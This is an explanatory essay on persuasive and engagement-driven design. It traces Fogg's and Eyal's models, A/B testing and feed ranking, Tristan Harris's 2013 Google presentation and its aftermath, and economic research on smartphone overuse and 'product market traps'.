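# Tech-industry warnings about persuasive design, from Tristan Harris's 2013 Google presentation to the regulation of addictive feeds

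## How apps came to measure and compete for attention

Persuasive design means designing a product to make people more likely to do a particular thing, such as open it again or stay longer. Shopkeepers and advertisers have long done something similar, but software lets a company record how each user responds and change the product accordingly, for millions of people at once. In February 2013 Tristan Harris, a product manager at Google, circulated a slide deck arguing that products competing for attention exploit known weaknesses in human judgment, and that a few large companies were responsible for the result. The argument has since influenced phone settings and come before American courts and European regulators. Most of the techniques Harris objected to were already well known to people working in Silicon Valley by 2013, and some were much older.

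### Attention as the scarce good

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described the scarcity of attention in a 1971 essay that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and the street soon had plenty of rabbits. As rabbits multiply, they leave less lettuce. Information likewise uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon added that the reader bears most of the cost of information. He suggested that friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but they did not cancel their subscriptions.

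Simon was thinking of managers buried in reports, and he wanted systems that would absorb more information than they passed on. A company that earns its money from advertising has reason to want the opposite. Suppose an app shows one advertisement every two minutes and earns a cent for each. A user who stays thirty minutes instead of twenty would bring in fifteen cents instead of ten. Across 100 million daily users, those ten extra minutes would be worth $5 million a day, so the company would have reason to assign engineers to even a small increase in how long people stay. The attention economy is this competition among products for people's limited time, usually funded by advertisers.

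Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, and her co-authors point out in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute that some companies gain more from clicks and interaction than from long visits. They argue that both kinds of company tune their feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because those numbers are proxies for the attention they sell. Harris had encountered the demand for attention as the founder of Apture, a start-up whose tool helped readers of news sites look things up. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (2017), he recalled that he recruited staff with talk of learning, while publishers such as *The Economist* bought the product because it kept readers on the page.

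### Fogg's model and Eyal's Hook

B.J. Fogg, then a graduate student in experimental psychology at Stanford, coined the word "captology" in 1993 for the study of computers as persuasive technologies. According to a 2010 profile in MIT Technology Review, Fogg first had to prove that computers could change behaviour at all; in one of his experiments, people did more work when the computer flattered them. He later ran a laboratory at Stanford and taught students who joined Facebook and Google or founded companies. Harris took Fogg's class, and his project partner there, Mike Krieger, co-founded Instagram.

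Fogg's best-known contribution is a model of when people act, set out in *A behavior model for persuasive design* (2009). In it, a person performs a behaviour only when motivation, ability and a trigger coincide. He now calls the trigger a "prompt" and abbreviates the model to B=MAP on his website, *Fogg Behavior Model*. Motivation and ability can partly compensate for each other, so a keen person will put up with a long form and an indifferent one may still tap a single button. A prompt works only when the two together are high enough. A message that a friend has posted a photo will do nothing for someone who is driving, but may well succeed ten minutes later when that person is on the sofa.

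For designers, the practical lesson is to work on ability first, because removing a step is easier than making people want something. The model has no units and does not predict how many people will respond, so it serves as a checklist for finding out why a design fails. It can be applied to any goal. Fogg's examples include a glowing pill-bottle cap that reminds patients to take their medicine, which he credited with raising compliance from 50 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent.

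Nir Eyal, who had worked in video games and advertising, turned such ideas into a recipe for repeat use. He developed it on his blog and then in *Hooked*, a book he published himself in January 2014. Nir and Far's *The Hooked Model*, from that blog, follows a user called Barbra through its four stages:

1. **Trigger.** Barbra sees a relative's photo in her Facebook feed. The first triggers come from outside, as e-mails or app icons. After enough repetitions a feeling such as boredom does the same job, and the company no longer has to pay to bring her back.
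2. **Action.** She clicks, which is about the least a person can do, and lands on the image-sharing site Pinterest.
3. **Variable reward.** Among many dull pictures are a few she loves, and she cannot tell which will come next.
4. **Investment.** She saves pictures and follows other users. This gives the site data about her taste, so the next trigger can suit her better.

Eyal puts the most emphasis on the third stage, the variable reward, which comes unpredictably after an action, as on a slot machine. Harris used the same comparison. The psychologist B.F. Skinner found that animals press a lever more often when the payoff varies, and that the habit fades more slowly once the payoffs stop. Eyal says nobody keeps opening the refrigerator to see the light come on, but people would if a different treat appeared each time. In Nir and Far's *Variable Rewards*, he sorts the payoffs into social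 approval, the search for goods or information, and the satisfaction of finishing or mastering something. By his account, e-mail offers all three and loses its pull once the inbox is empty, a point that an endless feed never reaches.

The animal experiments are solid, but the step from a lever to a feed is an analogy, and Eyal based the Hook on products that had already succeeded. "I don't do original research and don't intend to," he said in MIT Technology Review's *Compulsive Behavior Sells* (2015). The same article describes his methods in use at the travel company Expedia, which employed a "senior product manager of compulsion". Her team was building Scratchpad, a feature that stored a customer's past searches. Expedia judged it by its "compulsion rate", the share of users who come back within a day, and found the rate twice as high among people who used Scratchpad as among those who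 did not. That comparison is weak because people planning a holiday are more likely both to save their searches and to return the next day, with or without any hook.

### Testing on users

A/B tests give companies a better way to find out, and they have probably shaped products more than any theory of habit. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the design.

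The company still has to choose what to compare. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes common practice, drawing on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It uses "engagement" only for what a user does with an item, such as clicking, commenting or watching, and "retention" for the choice to come back, which companies count in daily users or sessions. In everyday use, "engagement" means any use a company can measure, including retention. Companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Teams often also have targets for six to twelve months, which the company checks by comparison with a group of users who never received the new features.

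Over several years of this routine, small gains can add up. One designer moves a button, another sends a notification an hour earlier, and a third makes the next video start by itself. The company keeps the versions that raise the metric and drops the rest. If 200 surviving changes each increase time spent by 0.1 per cent, and the gains multiply, time spent rises by about 22 per cent (1.001^200 ≈ 1.22). Real gains seldom combine so neatly. But nobody at the company has to want people to lose sleep, or even know why a version won. If a version won because tired people find it hard to stop, the test would show only that the metric rose.

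A metric can also mislead the company that relies on it. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, including those that pushed down clickbait. After a month, Cunningham and colleagues report, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A two-week test would probably have favoured the clickbait. Search engines have a related problem, because people who read the answer on the results page have no reason to click. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a ranking test in which an older click measure fell even though, by a model's estimate, more searchers were getting what they needed without clicking. When measures conflict, the paper relies on sessions per user, which is itself a measure of engagement.

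The routine has carried over to chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports an A/B test for every update of a chatbot in public use. The two main measures of success were "breadth", the average share of periods in which a person used the chatbot, and "depth", the average amount of use among those who used it.

### How a ranking formula works

Feeds apply the same logic to each post. A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts or videos each user sees. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that these systems optimize for engagement because a company can see at once whether someone clicked. The company may care about revenue or contented users, but it cannot measure how a single post affects either.

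In the usual design a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely a given user is to take each possible action on a given post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that employees have set, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

In an invented example, one post is a friend's holiday photo and another is a quarrel about parking. A like has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 3.

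| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score if a comment counts 2 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Parking quarrel | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

With a comment weight of 2, the feed ranks the photo above the quarrel. If an employee raises the weight to 5, the quarrel comes first, even though the posts and the user's habits haven't changed. The order switches at 3.5. People who post for a living notice which posts rank higher, and some of them will start more quarrels.

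Actual systems are messier, and Cunningham and colleagues mention formulas with hundreds of extra terms. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1 per cent on most platforms. The core is nonetheless public, because Twitter released its weights in 2023, the first large platform to do so. Narayanan noted in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* that the company gave a heavy weight to the chance that a user would reject a post as uninteresting. Twitter, now called X, published new code in January 2026, and xAI's *X algorithm* page still describes a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

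Narayanan argues that companies apply behavioural expertise mostly to the interface, rather than writing human weaknesses into such formulas. The ranking software, he says, finds patterns in what people have done before. If users slow down to look at something they dislike, and the formula rewards lingering, they will get more of it without anyone having planned that.

### Features that keep people using

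Four interface features recur in the disputes that followed. Infinite scroll keeps loading items as the user moves down a feed, so the feed has no natural stopping point. Autoplay starts the next video without the user asking, which reverses Fogg's advice about ease by requiring effort to stop instead of to continue. A push notification is a prompt in Fogg's sense, a message that an app sends to the phone while the app is closed. A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used an app or messaged a friend, and missing a day resets it to zero, which gives users with a long streak a reason not to skip a day.

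Regulators group such features under "addictive design". *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, by Spain's data protection and competition authorities (the AEPD and CNMC), applies the term to practices intended to make people use a service longer, more often or more intensively than they might otherwise choose. The authorities accept that a service may be engaging and that none of the usual techniques is necessarily unlawful on its own. They are concerned about design that undermines independent decisions, exploits vulnerabilities or obstructs natural exit points. Whether the resulting use is a medical addiction is disputed.

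A dark pattern is an interface that tricks or pressures people into a particular choice, such as a hidden cancel button that leaves them with a subscription they don't want. An endless feed is different because someone may have chosen every video and still regret the evening. One product can do both, for instance by making the switch that turns off autoplay hard to find.

### An ethical code from 1999

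People in Fogg's field had anticipated ethical problems. The Stanford Persuasive Tech Lab dates its teaching on ethics to 1997, and in 1999 Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed eight principles for designers in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*. Under these principles, an outcome or motive that would be wrong in ordinary persuasion is also wrong when a computer is used to persuade. Designers must take responsibility for every reasonably predictable outcome. They must not misinform users, and they must respect users' privacy as much as their own. Any product that passes personal information to a third party calls for close scrutiny. Designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except where disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. That exception leaves designers to judge whether their own goal is ethical. They should also never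 try to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander discussed a slot machine with a story so absorbing that people gamble away their savings. They blamed the machine's makers and buyers, and to some extent the gambler, and warned programmers against acting as mercenaries. They defined persuasion as an intentional effort to change attitudes or behaviour. A feed shaped by thousands of tests fits that definition awkwardly, because the people who built it may have intended only to improve a metric. The principle about predictable outcomes still applies to them, because a company that measures time spent in every test can foresee that people will spend more time on the feed.

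## Tristan Harris's 2013 presentation at Google

When Harris took Fogg's course at Stanford, only one of its ten sessions dealt with the ethics of persuasion, according to getAbstract's *The Binge Breaker*, a copy of the profile that Bianca Bosker wrote for *The Atlantic* in 2016. Fogg replied that ethics ran through the whole curriculum. Harris remembers a thought experiment from the last class, about what someone could do with a complete profile of how another person's mind works. But he told Tim Ferriss in *Fighting Skynet and Firewalling Attention* (2019) that the course was no "diabolical training ground". He and Krieger used the course to work on Send the Sunshine, an app they hoped would relieve depression.

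Harris left a master's program to start Apture, where he raised $4 million and had a team of twelve. He and a few other founders met privately as "Doubt Club" to discuss worries they could not admit to investors. In those meetings, he says, he faced up to what publishers were really buying from Apture. Google bought the company in 2011. Harris calls the sale a soft landing and says he felt he had failed.

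Harris went to work on Gmail. He told PBS NewsHour in 2017 that nobody on the team ever asked how to addict people to e-mail. They did ask whether a phone should buzz for every new message, and Harris pictured a billion phones buzzing at dinner. The team also discussed whether the screen should bounce when someone scrolled. After a year he was burnt out and meant to leave, but first he turned his worries into a slide deck.

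### Five weaknesses in human judgment

Harris called the deck *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention* (2013). Bosker gives its length as 144 slides, while the technology journalist Casey Newton gives it as 141 in *Google's new focus on well-being started five years ago with this presentation*. Near the start, Harris showed a Gmail inbox and a Facebook feed as places where people lose hours. He wrote that a handful of designers at Google, Apple and Facebook, mostly white men aged 25 to 35 living in San Francisco, were deciding how millions of people spent their attention. He answered "Not always" to the objection that users make their own choices, and named five weaknesses that lead people to act against their better judgment.

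People are bad at forecasting how long something will take. Harris showed a Facebook notification about a tagged photo, with a button to see it. He thought an honest version would ask users whether they wanted to interrupt what they were doing and spend the next twenty minutes on Facebook. Sharing an article might lead about 26 friends to spend ten minutes each reading it, or more than four hours in total. Clicking on a related video might mean staying up until three and feeling sick in the morning. Harris wanted products to help users foresee such consequences. His figures were illustrations, and he offered no data on how long a tagged photo keeps people on Facebook.

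Harris next described a weakness for variable rewards. He likened pulling down an inbox to refresh it to playing a slot machine, called such products "attention casinos", and asked for designs with fewer unpredictable rewards. Skinner's experiments support part of this, since unpredictable payoffs do make a habit persist. But Harris also wrote, without citing anything, that such rewards are the most addictive kind and that this is why slot machines make casinos the most money. A casino's takings from slot machines also depend on how many it installs, how fast people play and what share of each bet it keeps. A casino sets the odds so that players lose on average, whereas nobody sets the odds in an inbox, because messages arrive when people write them. A company that ranks a feed has far more control over what appears, so the comparison suits Facebook better than Gmail.

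Harris later became wary of the word "addiction". He told a British parliamentary committee that it was unhelpful because it groups phones with tobacco and leaves out the engineers who keep updating their techniques. HackerNoon reposted his evidence as *Examination of Tristan Harris for the Disinformation and Fake News Report*.

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Harris used the term for the fear of missing out. He wrote that people keep checking their messages as if any of them might report a nuclear explosion over their house, when it is more likely to be a kitten on rollerblades. He wanted designs that would let people disconnect without fear of missing something important. This is difficult because the software has to distinguish urgent messages from trivial ones, and hiding an urgent message would harm a user more than showing a hundred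 trivial ones.

Harris also drew on the distinction between fast and slow thinking. He argued that people decide differently when they pause, and that a feed that scrolls without effort removes the pause. He proposed leaving in a little friction, and could point to Google's own offices, which kept unhealthy snacks in jars, slightly out of sight. The getAbstract copy of Bosker's profile mentions a Google experiment in which employees ate fewer M&M's after the company moved them from clear to opaque containers. The experiment was about sweets, but it shows that a small obstacle can change behaviour while leaving the choice open.

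The last weakness Harris described was stress. "We actually stop breathing when we read our email," he wrote, an effect he called "email apnea". He added that the heart speeds up and the liver releases glucose and cholesterol between the first email and the tenth, and that people in this state give in more easily to impulses. His alternative was design that keeps people calm. This is the weakest part of the deck. The claim about breathing cannot be true of everyone who reads email. Acute stress does raise the heart rate and release glucose, but Harris supplied no measurements to show that an ordinary inbox is stressful enough to do so.

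Two statistics in the presentation have less to do with design than their placement suggests. Harris wrote that teenagers send 4,000 texts a month, one every six minutes they are awake. The arithmetic is roughly right (it is one every seven minutes for someone awake sixteen hours a day), but teenagers chose to write these messages to one another. He also cited the *Washington Post* as reporting that 28 per cent of accidents involve talking or texting on a mobile phone. That figure includes ordinary calls and doesn't show that phone use caused the accidents.

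Eyal, who taught companies many of the techniques that Harris objected to, told Bosker that asking designers to avoid them means asking them not to make products fun. He said that older generations always complain about new media and that people adapt. He has a point about variable rewards, since news from friends would be dull if it were predictable. His reply is weaker against the complaint that people struggle to forecast how much time they will spend, as when someone agrees to look at one photo and loses twenty minutes.

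### Why companies could not stop alone

Harris's argument about companies depends on only some of this psychology being true. He wrote that successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses, so a company cannot stop doing so without sacrificing growth. He called the result an arms race and a tragedy of the commons. In the standard example, herders share a pasture, and each gains by adding another cow until the grass is gone.

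Suppose two video apps compete for one person's evening, and each can switch autoplay on or off. The figures are invented.

| | App B: autoplay off | App B: autoplay on |
|---|---|---|
| **App A: autoplay off** | A gets 30 minutes, B gets 30 | A gets 20, B gets 50 |
| **App A: autoplay on** | A gets 50, B gets 20 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

Each company gains twenty minutes by switching autoplay on, whatever the other does. Both therefore switch it on, and the viewer spends 80 minutes instead of 60. In one respect this is worse than the pasture, because herders who ruin their grass all suffer and so have a reason to agree on limits. In the table, each company ends up with ten more minutes than if both had left autoplay off, while the viewer loses sleep. Neither company would want an agreement to leave it off. If the viewer had only 60 minutes to give, such an agreement would make sense to both,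 since they would otherwise pay engineers to build autoplay and end up with the same minutes as before.

Harris later told the British committee that even a company content with thirty minutes of a person's day must become more aggressive to keep that time as new rivals arrive. Facebook's two-year test suggested, however, that a company that looks far enough ahead may limit clickbait in its own interest. It has no such reason to give up a feature that permanently increases use.

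Harris concluded from this arms race that change had to come from the top, through large institutions whose standards reach millions of users. Writing as a former entrepreneur, he argued that niche start-ups were too small to change anything.

### Google's position, and YouTube

Google was such an institution. Harris wrote that it set the notification standards on more than half of the world's mobile phones, that hundreds of millions of people used its Chrome browser every day, and that millions of office workers spent a third of their day in its email. He also wrote that Google shaped more than 11 billion interruptions a day, but that figure seems to come from Apple's phone operating system, iOS. Just before giving it, Harris mentioned 4 trillion notifications sent in a year on iOS, which is just under 11 billion a day. If so, the deck has no count of Google's interruptions.

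He thought Google had "fortunate incentives" as well, because its main business was answering searches and letting people get on with their lives. This is a fair description of Search, which earns money when people click on an advertisement and gains little from keeping them there. In *Technology for today's world*, a post about its wellbeing tools, Google likewise described the goal of Search as giving an answer as fast as possible.

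The presentation's passage on incentives leaves out YouTube, which Google had bought seven years earlier. YouTube sells advertising around videos, so it earns more when people watch for longer. Harris knew of the problem from his own experience or other people's, because his example of bad forecasting was a night lost to YouTube. Newton points out that Google was also two years into building Google+, a social network meant to rival Facebook.

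When Bosker asked whether he felt guilty about joining Google, Harris conceded that YouTube benefits from keeping people at their screens. He defended his choice by saying that Gmail, Android and Chrome made the company the "first line of defense". By November 2017 Harris was listing Google, through YouTube, among the companies whose share price depends on holding attention. Only the deck's point about Android still holds. A company that controls the phone's settings can limit other companies' notifications without giving up its own main income, which Facebook could not do. But a strict rule would also have limited YouTube.

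### What Harris asked for

Harris made modest requests of Google, asking it to interrupt people less often, hold back unimportant notifications, and keep temptations further away while people were trying to get something done. He wanted messages grouped into digests by default, so that users who never opened the settings would still get fewer interruptions. He also wanted a design ethics team, modelled on the one that had standardised the look of Google's products. Newton notes that Harris mostly didn't recommend specific features, though one slide was a mock news page announcing an imaginary Google team to combat distraction.

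Harris ended by inviting colleagues to send screenshots of the products that distracted them most and to join a group called "Attention-respectful Googlers", which already had more than 1,500 members. Because the group was already that large, the surviving text is probably a later version than the one he first sent to about ten people. Revision would also explain why two journalists counted different numbers of slides.

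### How the deck spread

Harris expected to lose his job over the presentation. He said in 2017 that 150 people had it open at once the next morning, and 450 later that day. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, heard about it in three meetings. Bosker reported that more than 5,000 employees read it and that Page discussed it with Harris a year later. Former employees told Newton, who wrote about it in 2018, that tens of thousands eventually saw it. These figures can all be true, since they count different things at different times, but they all come from the memories of Harris or his former colleagues. Google declined to comment to either journalist.

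Harris's account of the presentation changed over time. In the slides, he wrote that a "handful" of designers influenced "millions of people". In January 2017 he told PBS NewsHour that he had written of 50 designers and a billion people, and by November he recalled two billion people. The slides are the better source for what he argued in 2013, though the later numbers may well be a better description of the industry in 2017.

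Accounts of the deck's effect agree more closely. Mamie Rheingold, who organised a question-and-answer session with Harris at headquarters, said he had started an open conversation in the company. Newton's sources said that employees kept citing the slides in internal disputes over attention-seeking features. But the products changed little. Chris Messina, then a designer at Google, recalled "a lot of head nods, and then people go back to work".

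An executive gave Harris a place in his New York lab to study ethical design. Harris chose the title design ethicist, though Bosker calls him a product philosopher. He spent the next three years asking in what ways people can be influenced, what it would mean to influence them ethically, and whose values should decide the aim. He has given two explanations for why this did not change the products. In 2016 he told Bosker that he had met "inertia", because teams had road maps to follow and fixed what was obviously broken before rethinking what worked. Some colleagues also thought he was proposing a ban on social media, or merely fewer notifications. In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2019, he said that he had failed because companies "don't have the right incentive to change", and that only outside pressure had ever made them change.

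The second explanation contradicts the deck, in which Google's incentives were the reason for hope, but a colleague's account gives it some support. Messina told Newton that Google's leaders were preoccupied in 2013 with the threat from Facebook, and that Harris had given them nothing to help them win. Inertia and bad incentives are hard to tell apart from inside a company, because companies tend to make time for proposals that would raise revenue.

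Sources disagree about when Harris left Google. Bosker's profile, published in November 2016, dates his departure to "last December", meaning December 2015. Newton gives 2016, as does Deutsche Telekom's biography, *Vita Tristan Harris*. Bosker wrote closest to the event, and a departure around the turn of the year would account for both dates.

### Whether it led to Google's 2018 programme

In May 2018 Google announced a set of "digital wellbeing" tools for Android and YouTube. Paul Marsden, the psychologist who posted a transcript of the deck, wrote that it had "kicked off" the company's new focus. Harris's own organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, made a smaller claim in a newsletter to its members, *An Important Turning Point for the Tech Industry*. It credited public pressure and said that Google's announcement included suggestions from the deck. Newton matched the new version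 of Android to Harris's requests for digests, more friction and fewer interruptions.

Google's account doesn't mention Harris. Maggie Stanphill, who led the programme, told senators that it came from "extensive research and investigation" (*Testimony of Maggie Stanphill*, 2019). A Google post quoted in beSpacific's *Google publishes new research on digital well being* describes a study that two employees began in 2017, after Android had started bundling notifications. They observed a small group of smartphone users and reviewed 112 earlier interviews, and Google used the results to help design the tools, NDTV reported. Google's *The search for JOMO* (the "joy of missing out") describes their finding that people wanted to put their phones aside without worrying about missing anything urgent. Harris had written something similar about loss aversion. The researchers may have got the idea from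 his deck, which much of the company had seen, or from the people they interviewed.

No public document from inside Google links a feature to Harris's slides. The two were five years apart, and Harris testified that his efforts inside the company failed, which makes a direct influence less likely. Any influence was most likely indirect, through employees who kept citing the slides and through the public campaign Harris began after he left.

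Google later created some form of the team Harris had asked for. By September 2020, a Digital Wellbeing team working across Google had helped write four design principles, according to Material Design (2020), the company's guide for interface designers. In Google Design's *Designing for Digital Wellbeing*, staff say they turned to better defaults after some users felt shamed by reports of their screen time. Defaults had been central to the deck's request for digests, but the daily digest YouTube introduced in 2018 was optional, and by Stanphill's description it worked only for users who set a time to receive it.

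## Whether design for engagement manipulates people

Harris wrote that successful products exploit people's weaknesses. Many critics since then have called the practice manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of engaging it, though philosophers disagree about the exact definition. Step by step, the charge is:

1. People have predictable weaknesses of judgment and self-control.
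2. Engagement optimisation, which means choosing designs or content by how much measured use they should produce, finds those weaknesses and uses them.
3. People therefore use the products more than they would want to on reflection.
4. Influence of this kind is manipulation.
5. Manipulation wrongs the people it affects, whatever else it does to them.

Someone could agree that people overuse their phones but deny that anyone manipulated them, or accept that they were manipulated but deny that manipulation is always wrong.

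Few people would dispute that people have these weaknesses. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a survey that asked about 2,000 Americans which things they did too much or too little. Social media and smartphone use came in the top five, along with exercise, diet and saving for retirement. It is harder to show that engagement optimisation works by exploiting such weaknesses, because a test that favours versions of an app that are harder to stop using will also favour versions that are better.

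### What a longer visit means

Companies usually answer the charge of manipulation by appealing to revealed preference, the idea that what people do shows what they want. On this view, someone who watches for an hour must have wanted to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a company that reasons this way to a party host who finds an empty bowl of potato chips. The guest who emptied it may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

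They built a mathematical model in which each user has two selves. The impulsive self responds only to the item on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities decide how a visit goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with that time.
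- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

At first the reflective self is enjoying the visit. This lasts for 1/(1−*q*) items on average, and each brings a net gain of *v*−*W*. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as one item after another hooks the impulsive self. That adds *p*/(1−*p*) items on average, and each costs the user *W* in lost time. Adding the two parts together gives:

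items per visit = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

welfare per visit = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

Suppose an item is worth 2 and the alternative is worth 1. The table shows what happens when an app changes its content. The figures are invented.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
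| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

In both the second and third rows, visits grow from five items to eight, but the user is much better off in one case and loses more than half the benefit of visiting in the other. The company can't tell the two cases apart from the length of the visit. If it makes the content any more moreish than in the last row, visiting becomes worse than not visiting, so the user stops coming and engagement drops from ten items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the most engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. They think this may be why some people with very high engagement suddenly delete their accounts.

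The company in this model wants only to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it assumes their behaviour is a reliable guide to what they want. Advertising revenue would give it a further reason not to check whether this is true.

Moreishness is not always bad in the model. If the more gripping videos are also the better ones, engagement and welfare rise together up to a point, then diverge. How far a real feed has moved toward or past that point depends on its content and can't be determined from the model alone. The model also optimistically assumes that users know how impulsive they are and stay away once visiting no longer benefits them. People who overrate their self-control would keep coming back even when visiting left them worse off.

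### How much use people would rather avoid

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure the overuse. In 2020 they recruited adults with Android phones through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. An app called Phone Dashboard recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists defined addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. They tested for each with a separate randomly assigned treatment.

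"Digital Addiction" tested for habit by paying some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of selected smartphone apps over three weeks. They reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes less. This lasting reduction is evidence of habit, because otherwise their use would have returned to its old level as soon as the payments stopped.

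To test for self-control problems, the economists let some participants set daily limits on each app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, Phone Dashboard closed the app, and most participants could not override it immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 89 per cent did, and 78 per cent still had limits that restricted their use in the last weeks of the study. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Someone content with an hour of Instagram has no reason to pay for a limit on it, so this is strong evidence that many people use these apps more than they want to.

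The 22 minutes understate the problem if use is habit-forming, because too much use today also leads to more use tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues put the results of both treatments into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of all use. This is the study's best-known number, but it depends on assumptions about how demand behaves, whereas the experiment measured the effects of the payments and the limits directly.

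The excess also varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2026), a policy brief that restates the findings, puts it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. The participants were adult volunteers, studied at the start of the pandemic and before short videos had spread to most platforms. Weighting the sample to resemble the American population makes the estimate larger. But the surveys guided people in setting limits to match their own ideal, and the economists expect that the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

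The greater problem for the charge of manipulation is that the experiment did not compare designs. Everyone used the same feeds, autoplay and notifications. Weak self-control also leads people to eat too much and go to bed too late, and it did so before companies ran A/B tests. The 31 per cent is the share of use that comes from weak self-control, and nobody knows how much of it would remain if the apps stopped optimising for engagement.

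The 2026 brief contains a useful test of whether a feature is addictive or merely engaging. A feature is addictive, in the economists' sense, if people use it but would choose in advance to be without it. It is merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds increase the time people spend in an app, so a company's usual metrics will not separate them, but an experiment could offer people the choice of next week's app with or without autoplay. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on the distinction. Platforms can also ask users which posts they value and rank posts by the answers, as some have tried.

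The same brief gives defenders of the industry some support. Under simplifying assumptions, self-control problems cost each user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across 254 million Americans. By comparison, estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. The payments raised an index of wellbeing by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. In a 2025 study, giving up Facebook or Instagram for five more weeks improved a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations.

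Most people probably gain from social media on balance, even though they use it too much. That is a good argument against a ban, but a weaker answer to the charge of manipulation, because a business can wrong customers who benefit overall, as a garage does when it pads the bill for a good repair.

### Using a product and wishing it away

Researchers usually estimate a platform's value by asking people how much money they would need to give it up while everyone else stays. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) doubts that this is the right question. A student who quits Instagram alone loses the photos and also misses whatever friends arrange there, but if Instagram did not exist, the friends would make those plans somewhere else.

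In 2023 they offered more than 1,000 American college students a series of choices about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake. The students gave three valuations, and the averages for users of each platform were as follows.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wants for quitting while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user wants when the researchers also ask other participants to quit | $39 | $37 |
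| Amount a user would pay for all participants to quit, including that user | $24 | $6 |

The first and last rows show that the average TikTok user would demand $55 to leave alone for a month but would pay $24 for everyone on campus to leave together. By these averages, a month with TikTok is $24 worse than a month in which nobody on campus has it. A month as the only person without it is another $55 worse, for a total of $79. People spend time on TikTok to avoid being left out, and the usual method counts that avoided loss as a benefit of the product.

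Bursztyn and his co-authors call this a product market trap. They found that 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay something for users to leave the platform together. When they repeated the exercise with map apps, which have little social pull, the average student wanted to keep them. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), which restates the work, reports that only 5 per cent would prefer a world without map apps. Among users who wished a platform did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason they gave for staying, and the main motive for 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok.

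There are reasons to treat the exact amounts with caution. About half of the students who began the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study. The joint exit would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45 per cent. The share of users who would pay for a joint exit also differed from the share who said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. For TikTok, 60 per cent would pay but only 33 per cent preferred a world without it, while for Instagram the figures were 46 and 57 per cent. Some students may have wanted a month off TikTok without wanting it to disappear permanently.

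Even so, the study weakens the revealed-preference defence in a way that the evidence on self-control does not. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the trap can catch rational people who have no trouble putting their phones down, because each of them is better off staying as long as the others stay.

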